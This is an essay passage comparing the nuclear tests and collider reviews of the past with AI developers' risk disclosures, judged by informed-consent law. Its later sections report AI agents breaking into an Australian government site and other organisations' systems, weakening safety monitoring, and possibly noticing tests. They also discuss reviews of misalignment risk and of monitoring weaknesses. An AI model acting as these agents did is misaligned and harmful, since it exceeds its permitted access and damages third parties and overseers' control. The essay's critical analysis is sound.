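The main surviving calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Where the three were unsure of the physics, they chose assumptions that made ignition more likely, but the calculated losses still exceeded the energy produced. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. At the most dangerous temperature, this removed about 1.6 times as much energy as fusion could supply. That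 temperature was tens of billions of degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. LA-602 nevertheless concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

Häggström compares the last sentence of LA-602 to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which said that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, but that further research was needed. He argues that in both cases the people in charge went ahead anyway. But LA-602 is from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so nobody at the test could have read that sentence. They did go ahead without the measurements, which researchers at Oak Ridge made in the 1950s. Those showed that nitrogen fuses even less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

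People often give the chance of burning the atmosphere as three in a million, a figure from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, which says Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been higher than that. Buck adds that the calculated chance was "slightly less". In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited the figure as the probability itself, and Bethe replied that ignition was simply impossible, not a matter of probabilities. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. LA-602 contains no probability, so three in a million is at best a private limit that Compton described to Buck fourteen years later.

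If Compton did set that limit, he set it for about 2.3 billion people, and a risk that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. But if Bethe had good reason to be certain, the physicists did not knowingly gamble with anyone's life by going ahead. The episode is better evidence that the question was left to a few scientists in a secret project, who raised it, answered it and checked one another's work. The public could not follow the reasoning until March 1946, when Bethe published an article comparing the air around a bomb with the inside of a star.

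### The people downwind of Trinity

The Manhattan Project knew that the bomb would throw radioactive debris into the air, which would later come down as fallout. About three weeks before the Trinity test, Oppenheimer wrote that even on the most extreme assumptions no community would receive a serious dose. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, by the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2021), the army had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready for an evacuation, which only the physicist Joseph Hoffman could order. Officials had also prepared two false press releases. Both said that an ammunition dump had blown up, and one added that it had contained gas shells, to explain why people had to leave.

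The residents couldn't refuse a test they knew nothing about, but the possibility of trouble from a powerful official seems to have affected the choice of site. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, insisted that the test not displace Native Americans, supposedly because he wanted to avoid dealing with Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior.

Rain could have brought dangerous amounts of fallout down on a small area, so Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the explosion from 4:00 to 5:30 a.m., although more people would then be awake to see it. They would not postpone it to another day, because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam.

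Three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 20 roentgens (the standard unit of radiation exposure at the time) an hour in a canyon about 20 miles away. The project's doctors had set 15 as the limit for evacuation. Hoffman's team did not call for an evacuation, on the grounds that nobody lived where the readings were high. But a couple named Ratliff and their young grandson lived about a mile from the canyon, and officials found them only the next day. The doctors decided to leave the Ratliffs where they were, and noted that rain had probably carried fallout into their drinking water.

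Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, estimated that the Ratliffs received about 49 roentgens over six weeks. That is roughly ten times what an American nuclear worker is now allowed to receive in a year. The estimated dose was within the project's limit of 75 roentgens in two weeks, but the safety plan advised people at the test not to accept more than 5 in one exposure.

Hoffman's monitors kept signed notes in case anyone sued. The air base announced that a store of explosives had blown up without hurting anyone. *National Cancer Institute Continues Federal Government’s False Narrative about Trinity Test*, by the campaign group Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, reports that Hempelmann later said some people were probably over-exposed but nobody could prove it: "So we just assumed that we got away with it."

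The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) quotes the US Centers for Disease Control as concluding that nobody warned New Mexicans before the Trinity test, evacuated them, or told them about the health hazards afterwards. The war may excuse the failure to warn them, but it is a poor excuse for saying nothing afterwards, since the bombing of Hiroshima made the weapon public three weeks later.

Simon, Bouville and Beck (2021) recount in *Estimated Radiation Doses and Projected Cancer Risks for New Mexico Residents* that the first estimate of how fallout from the Trinity test affected New Mexicans appeared in 2020. The National Cancer Institute's summary, quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NCI Virtual Briefing on results from the Study to Estimate Radiation Doses*, says the test caused "perhaps several hundred cancers". JD Supra gives a range of 290 to 1,000, and notes that New Mexico began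 recording cancer cases only 30 years after the test. Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* that the fallout reached 46 states within ten days.

### Castle Bravo

After the war the United States moved its largest tests to the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. In February 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave for the good of mankind, and their leader, Juda, agreed. This was doubtful consent because the islanders were living under American military rule, expected to return soon, and did not know that Washington had already chosen their atoll. Most of their descendants still live elsewhere. From 1947 the United States governed the islands as a trustee for the United Nations, with a duty to protect the inhabitants' health and land.

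On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers had predicted about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb produced 15 because one form of lithium in its fuel, which they had expected to be almost inert, reacted. Some hours before the test, forecasters had seen that winds at some heights were blowing towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles away. The navy had moved Rongelap's people out of the way of much smaller bombs in 1946, but in 1954 the commanders neither moved nor warned them.

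White ash fell on Rongelap, and children played in it. Many people began to vomit, and later their skin burned and their hair fell out. American forces first evacuated their 28 servicemen from a nearby atoll, then evacuated the islanders about two days after the explosion. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, announced that there had been no burns and that everyone was well.

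Ash also covered the 23 crew members of the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All of them fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability.

Within days American doctors began Project 4.1, a secret study of how the fallout had affected the islanders. Treating radiation sickness required examining the patients, but the doctors were also collecting data for the military, and they did not ask the islanders for informed consent to research. In 1956 Merril Eisenbud, an official of the commission, said that another exposed atoll, Utirik, was safe to live on but by far the most contaminated place in the world, and that it would be very interesting to collect data there. The commission let the people of Rongelap go home in 1957 and continued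 to study them. They left again in 1985 because they feared for their children.

In April 1954 Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, or at least to see that the Americans took every precaution. The petition is clear evidence of refusal. The UN's Trusteeship Council, which was supposed to protect the islanders and included the United States, recommended precautions but let the tests continue. The United States exploded about 50 more bombs in the islands before it stopped in 1958.

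### Fallout on everyone

Castle Bravo turned fallout into a worldwide political issue. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and in 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. American scientists had considered global contamination much earlier. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, a secret report from March 1947, estimated how many bombs it would take to cause it (Reines, 1947).

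Between 1945 and 1980, five countries carried out more than 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke note that the tests doubled the concentration of radioactive carbon in the air during the 1960s and that some of it remains in people's bodies. When fallout peaked in 1963, it added about 5% to the radiation dose an average person gets each year from natural sources. In 1991 the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated that fallout would cause 430,000 fatal cancers by 2000, on the debatable assumption that even the smallest dose adds some risk.

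That is about one death for every 10,000 people, which is around the highest threshold for concern that Hansson could find. A defender of the tests could argue that nuclear deterrence kept the peace and justified a small risk to each person. An American might accept that argument, but a farmer in India was exposed to the same fallout without any promise of American protection.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. France and China did not sign. President Kennedy told Americans that they should care about even one damaged baby "who may be born long after we are gone", although he had ordered atmospheric tests the year before. The treaty shows that rival governments can agree to stop endangering the whole world when their citizens object and each side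 can detect cheating. But the three governments did not have to give up testing altogether, and they continued it underground.

Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its nuclear tests in Polynesia. Australia argued that France violated its sovereignty by depositing fallout on its territory without its consent, and that Australia had the right to decide whether its people should be exposed to this radiation. The court told France to avoid such tests while the case continued, but France rejected the court's jurisdiction and kept testing. In December 1974 the judges held by nine votes to six that no dispute remained, because France had publicly promised to stop testing in the atmosphere. They therefore never decided whether a state needs another's consent before spreading fallout on its territory.

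Australia's own history casts doubt on the assumption behind its claim, that a government can give or refuse consent for everyone in its territory. In 1950 Prime Minister Robert Menzies agreed to British atomic tests in Australia without consulting his cabinet, and fallout later reached Aboriginal people whom nobody had asked.

### Paying the victims

According to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, Americans who sued the government for failing to warn them of radiation hazards lost in the appeal courts. Congress responded in 1990 with a law that apologised to people downwind of the Nevada tests and compensated those who had developed certain cancers. The law also covered uranium miners, but not people who had lived near the Trinity test site.

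Residents near the Trinity test site became eligible for compensation only in July 2025 (Axios, *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later*, 2025). The compensation law had lapsed the year before. Congress revived it as one provision of a huge tax and spending bill, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 (Kimball, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*, 2025).

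Under the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), people can qualify for compensation if they spent at least a year in an affected area between September 1944 and November 1962 and have had one of the listed diseases. The programme ends on 31 December 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 17 November that it had awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible people. Since July 2025 it had received over 67,000 claims and approved over 14,000, with payments of $25,000 to $100,000 each. ICT reports that a proposed bill would raise the maximum payment to $150,000 and give people 15 more years to apply.

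Someone who was thirty at the time of the Trinity test would have been 110 when the law first covered them. Families can claim for relatives who have died, but many victims never learned that the government might have made them ill. The Marshallese have fared worse in that most of the damages they were awarded remain unpaid. A tribunal set up under their 1986 agreement with the United States awarded more than $2 billion, but the agreement had provided only $150 million.

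Neither programme made the exposures permissible. Someone who accepts $100,000 for cancer has not thereby agreed to the test.

### Judging the past

President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994, after newspapers reported that government-sponsored doctors had once injected hospital patients with plutonium. The committee had to consider whether it was fair to judge the scientists of 1945 by rules that came later. In its 1995 report, it judged past conduct by three standards: some basic principles that it thought apply at any time, such as not deceiving people and not treating them merely as a means; the government's own policies at the time; and the professional ethics of the day.

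The committee also separated whether an act was wrong from how much blame a person deserves for it. People may have an excuse if they couldn't have known the relevant facts, or if almost nobody in their society could see the moral problem. This distinction is sensible because it lets us say that someone wronged the plutonium patients without claiming that every doctor involved was wicked.

Secrecy can show whether the excuse that nobody at the time saw anything wrong is believable. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memo directed officials not to release documents about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The excuse is hard to believe in this case, because officials expected that people might object.

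Ignorance excuses some of the misjudgments officials made at Trinity about where fallout would land, but not their silence afterwards. It is a weaker excuse for Castle Bravo, because officials had learned about fallout from nine years of tests and the Nuremberg Code was already seven years old. The committee found no evidence that the United States had exposed the Marshallese on purpose, as some islanders believe, but it criticised the way doctors had combined research with treatment.

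### Satellites, needles and colliders

Other projects have imposed risks on the whole world, or on something everyone shares, with much more openness than Trinity.

| Project | What its planners expected | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starfish Prime, 1962: the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific | Little lasting effect on the belts of radiation around the Earth | Astronomers in several countries | The radiation damaged several satellites, including Britain's first, and the pulse put out street lights in Hawaii |
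| Project West Ford, 1961–63: the US military put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals | Sunlight would push the needles down within a few years | Astronomers and the Soviet government | Most came down, but some clumps are still in orbit |
| Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), New York, 2000 | No danger, according to a review that the laboratory published in 1999 | A few critics, one of whom sued | No harm |
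| Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Geneva, 2008 | No danger, according to a review that its operator, CERN, published in 2008 | Critics who sued in the United States and Europe | No harm |

The dispute over Project West Ford helped shape the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires states to consult one another, but not to obtain consent, before an experiment that might harmfully interfere with other countries' activities in space.

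Some people feared that the colliders might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. The reviewers mainly answered that cosmic rays have caused similar or more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the laboratories published their reasoning, so any physicist could look for mistakes.

One early paper on RHIC estimated that the risk of disaster was at most about one in 50 million over ten years. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in 2004 that for six billion people this could still mean 120 expected deaths, and argued that the limit was not nearly strict enough. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg added in 2010 that a safety argument can be wrong. If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but one in 10,000 such calculations contains a serious flaw, the chance of a flaw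 may matter more than the calculated risk. Relying on several independent arguments reduces this problem, and the LHC review had more than one.

The collider laboratories did not ask outsiders for permission, but they do not seem to have wronged anyone. They had strong published evidence that the risk was negligible, so premise 1, which concerns serious risks, did not apply. If AI developers had similar evidence, they could make the same defence.

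### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Ratliffs were told nothing about the test until it was over, whereas AI executives have warned the public about extinction for years. This counts in the developers' favour. Governments stopped testing in the atmosphere only after people learned about fallout, and warnings about AI could lead to similar public pressure. But warning people is not the same as asking their permission, and a warning would have helped the Ratliffs more than it helps anyone now, since they could have left home for a few weeks.

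Developers who say publicly that their technology might kill everyone can't claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen it. People in the 2020s also know far more about consent than people did in 1945, though philosophers still disagree about which risks require it.

The developers also see a much larger danger than the physicists did. Bethe was certain that the air would not burn, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is over 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Physicists could calculate how fast hot air loses energy, but nobody can calculate the motives of a future AI in the same way, so Hubinger's figure may be far too high or too low. That uncertainty is a reason to want better evidence before going ahead, which LA-602 also recommended.

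Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Compton and Oppenheimer continued the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. That wartime fear is a more serious reason than a company's revenue. But Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, and by then the reasons for going ahead were the war with Japan and the talks at Potsdam. AI developers may say that they too are in a race, and that China could win it. Since a project started in a race can continue after the original rival has gone, developers who rely on this excuse should say what would make them stop.

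The US government, which conducted the nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, could claim some authority from its voters, though not from the Marshallese. AI companies have no such authority, but they are easier to restrain than a secret weapons programme because the public knows about their work and a legislature can regulate or ban it.

Nuclear testing has had victims and an AI catastrophe has not, but this difference is relevant only to how likely the danger is. It doesn't settle whether developers may impose that danger. Trinity had no victims either on 15 July 1945, the day before the test. If the Manhattan Project wronged the Ratliffs, it did so by exposing them without their agreement, and it would have wronged them even if none of them had ever fallen ill.

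Compensation would be impossible after extinction, and it could fail even after a smaller disaster. The Marshallese won damages, but the fund that was supposed to pay them was nearly empty. A company whose model killed a million people would owe $100 billion at the highest rate now paid to victims of the Trinity test, and the company might not survive the disaster.

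## Whether AI developers' risk disclosures meet a consent standard

AI developers warn the public about extinction and publish long reports on what their models can do. A defender of the developers might say that people who hear the warnings and carry on with their lives are at least informed, even if nobody has asked for their consent. Courts have set out in some detail what a doctor must tell a patient, and the same tests can be applied to the developers' disclosures.

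### What a doctor has to tell a patient

In 1959 a Washington surgeon, William Spence, performed back surgery on Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist. Spence did not mention that roughly 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, and he told Canterbury's mother that the surgery was no more serious than any other operation. The next day Canterbury lost the use of his legs, and he never fully recovered.

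American courts had mostly judged doctors' disclosures by what other doctors usually told their patients. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington held instead that a doctor must disclose every material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding about the treatment. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen if the patient does nothing. The court added that even a very small chance of death may be material.

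The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to produce large babies, and there was a 9–10% risk that her son's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician knew this but did not tell her, because serious injury to the baby was rare and the obstetrician thought that diabetic women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did stick, and the boy has cerebral palsy. The court held that doctors must also disclose a risk that matters to the particular patient, even if most people would ignore it. Bombarding the patient with technical information or getting a signature on a form does not fulfil this duty.

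Montgomery needed to know the risk because knowing it might have led her to refuse a vaginal birth, which was partly why her obstetrician had not told her.

For research, the American Common Rule also requires the consent process to begin with a short, focused account of the key information most likely to help someone see why they might or might not want to take part. No court has applied any of these rules to an AI company's dealings with the public, so this section uses them only as a moral standard.

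### Which documents reach the public

Some of what developers write about risk goes on their websites, and some goes only to officials.

| Document | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Test results for a new model | Everyone |
| Safety frameworks | The dangers a company tests for, and what it will do if it finds them | Everyone |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The company's case that its models' risks are low | Everyone, with parts blacked out |
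| OpenAI's misbehaviour reports | Cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised | Everyone |
| Terms of service | Rules for users and limits on what the company will pay if something goes wrong | Everyone |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Catastrophic risks from models that a company uses itself | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident reports under California law | Critical safety incidents | The same office, which will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
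| Model reports under the EU code | A full assessment of a model's most serious risks | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company of this size.

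New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the 15 days to 72 hours. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that clause. In Europe, most leading developers have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta refused. Signatories need to publish a summary of their reports only if this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

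Investors have better protection against incomplete risk disclosures than anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed the prospectus for a sale of shares. American securities law lets buyers sue if a prospectus leaves out a material risk, but someone who owns no shares can't sue over what a system card leaves out.

### "Low" and "somewhat unlikely"

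A 1% risk of paralysis was large enough that Spence had to mention it, so a risk of death anywhere near Hubinger's figure is plainly material. Developers do mention the risk, but it is hard to find out from their formal documents how large they think it is.

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rated the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible" (*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of a similar risk from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with a series of claims and gives each a verbal grade, ranging from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely".

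People interpret words for probability very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. European drug leaflets avoid this problem by attaching numbers to the words. A "rare" side effect, for example, may affect up to one person in 1,000.

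Anthropic's staff have given figures for the risk from AI. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Anthropic can fairly object that a precise figure would mislead people, because drug companies count side effects in thousands of patients and nobody has a similar count of AI catastrophes. A company could ask all its researchers for their estimates anonymously and publish the spread. This would not establish the true risk, but it would show how much the researchers disagree, just as a patient would want to know whether surgeons disagreed about the risk of an operation.

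The low rating and the 25% are compatible. Anthropic's report covers the models it had on 15 July 2026, whereas Amodei and Hubinger were talking about where AI as a whole is heading. Someone who read only the report would learn that the present step in AI development is fairly safe, but could miss that the people taking it fear the later steps. A surgeon planning five operations, each of which makes the next possible, would have to tell the patient about more than the first.

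Definitions of "catastrophic" also vary widely. Under SB 53, a catastrophe can be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of reaching that threshold within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. These figures are beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction. The paper also cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%.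 A patient facing this range of risks would need to be told about all of it, including the low end.

Developers do better at admitting what they don't know. In its August report, Anthropic warns that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may notice tests more often than it thinks. In October, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why two agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News. Both companies come close to the disclosure of uncertainty that *Canterbury* would require of a doctor.

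### What the public version leaves out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

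METR's reviewers had also read examples that the public version omits, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission is a serious failing by the test in *Canterbury*, because the examples changed the experts' assessment rather than merely adding detail. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review, but it did neither and let METR disclose this.

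Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A precise account of where monitoring fails would help a hacker, and might help a future model that had read it during training. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company gave a different reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which was that it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, and faster rivals could increase the danger to everyone. But a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. A surgeon seeking a patient's consent could not refuse to explain the operation because a rival hospital might copy it.

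METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's opinion is less independent than a second opinion from a doctor the patient has chosen. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR has no authority which Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic can carry on even if METR publishes a poor verdict. But the conclusion that METR is "no meaningful check" goes too far, because an organisation that Anthropic controlled would hardly have called the company's report far from adequate.

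### The option of doing nothing

Both courts required doctors to discuss alternatives, and *Canterbury* included the alternative of no treatment. System cards and risk reports contain little about alternatives. The outline of the August report in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* shows a section on the benefits of Anthropic's operating as a frontier company, which is like a doctor's argument for the proposed treatment. People asked to consent to the risk would also want to know what would happen if the company built only narrower systems, waited ten years or closed.

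Developers do discuss slowing or stopping outside their risk disclosures. In September Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Developers usually say they don't stop altogether because others would carry on with less care. This may be correct, but it still means that the company has considered the alternative on the public's behalf and told the public its conclusion.

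A developer that sincerely thinks closing down would achieve nothing could find some support for not discussing that option in *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor need offer only the alternatives the doctor judges reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would support that judgment. But there is no settled body of professional opinion about whether to build superintelligence. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to back work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so many people in the field consider slower development a reasonable alternative.

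### Reading 186 pages

The August report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, which was written to explain one of the report's three main parts. A typical reader would need most of a day to read the whole report, and much longer to judge it. According to METR, even its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence on research speed.

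Nobody seems to have tested how well ordinary readers understand a system card or a risk report. Research on simpler documents isn't encouraging. In *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (2015), Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of people who had joined clinical trials. About three-quarters understood that they could leave at any time, but only 55% could name at least one risk, although they had talked to a doctor or nurse and signed a form.

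Terms of service are a worse basis for consent. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Nearly all of them agreed, and 98% missed the clause. AI companies' terms do not warn users about extinction. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users warn that answers may be wrong and limit the company's liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater.

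Developers could easily fix much of this. The Common Rule's key information would fit on a page. Developers would explain that some of their senior staff think AI could kill everyone within a decade, that other experts think the risk is far lower, and that nobody yet knows how to control AI much more capable than people. They would also describe the hoped-for cures and the reasons for not waiting. However, they would have to tell readers that they will be exposed to the risk whether or not they consent, and no review board would approve a consent form that included this statement.

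### Three months in Canberra

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into another agency's website, which publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released.

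OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed the Australian government about a "security vulnerability", using an address where the public can report weaknesses in government websites. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out the model's instructions, and that there was no sign the model had seen patients' records. Nobody read the email for a day and a half. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and the public heard on 24 September, when Anthony Albanese announced the breach and complained that the company had taken "way too long", as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports.

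The harm was slight. The government said that nobody's personal information had been exposed, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". The 54 days were a failure of monitoring, since OpenAI couldn't disclose a breach it hadn't noticed, but it knew about the breach during the 29 days and had no such excuse. The Australian officials weren't very open either. In the messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

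SB 53 probably would not have required a report to California, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. This is a poor rule for a danger whose early signs may be harmless. An agent that breaks into a server after being denied data matters because of what a more capable agent might do.

Anthropic has also learned of some incidents late. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions when the company's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. One happened in January but was discovered only in August, because the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It told everyone affected. The August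 report also disclosed, as The Next Web points out, that filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon had been off for contractors for eleven months. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack on the AI firm Hugging Face until well after others had contained it.

A company that volunteers this information deserves credit, since some of it would otherwise have stayed secret. But consent requires disclosure before exposure, just as a patient must hear about a risk before an operation. Reports of past incidents can inform consent to the next model, but only if people outside the company have a say in it. Even a system card usually comes too late, because the company has already trained the model and often used it internally. The August report revealed one model that Anthropic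 had no plans to release, and people had already been exposed to whatever danger it posed.

### Private fears and sales pitches

Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI at Anthropic, partly supported Coxon's claim that executives are more afraid than they admit to the press. In a post that Axios quoted, Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the critic So8res (2026) adds the example of a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and Amodei began talking about whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic.

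Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, and an evasive answer in one interview proves little about someone who signed the 2023 extinction statement and has publicly mentioned a 25% chance of disaster. A letter from Anthropic to Congress is better evidence of softening. In it, the company wrote that the break-ins during tests were best understood as the result of a wrongly configured system, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, according to Mowshowitz, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a public post dated 31 August, named two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Legislators deciding whether to restrict AI would have found the post's explanation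 much more material than the letter's.

Other critics complain, conversely, that the companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, intentionally or not. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, reasons that investors who hear that a technology could end civilisation will assume it can also handle routine work such as answering emails. OpenAI and Anthropic are both pursuing share offerings that could value them at a trillion dollars or more.

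Serazio's point plausibly describes how some investors hear the warnings. It fits badly with Coxon's claim as an explanation of why the companies give them, since people who invented a danger for publicity would be louder about it in public than in private. A warning that helps sales can also be true. Serazio's point still matters for consent, because people learn how powerful the product is from a warning designed to impress them, but they need to know what a patient would need to know, which is how likely it is to hurt them and what else they could do.

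Regulators have become interested in the gap between what AI companies know and what they tell people. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has not found that either company did anything wrong.

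The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices, which is close to the test in *Canterbury*. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Consumers can hardly avoid a risk of extinction. Still, Congress wrote the unfairness test to protect consumers in the marketplace, and it is unclear what the FTC could do for someone who has never used a chatbot.

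### Telling people and asking them

Developers can say with some justification that hardly any other industry has been so open about the dangers of its own product. In 1994, by contrast, the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Amodei counts Anthropic's extensive reports and its support for SB 53 among the safety measures it has taken at a commercial cost. A company could easily fix some of the faults above by publishing the range of its staff's estimates, writing a one-page summary and reporting incidents within days.

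A developer that did all this perfectly would be like Häggström's taxi driver if the driver had explained the odds clearly, described the longer route, checked that the passengers understood, and then accelerated. The driver would have hidden nothing, but the passengers would not have agreed to the risk or had a chance to refuse it.

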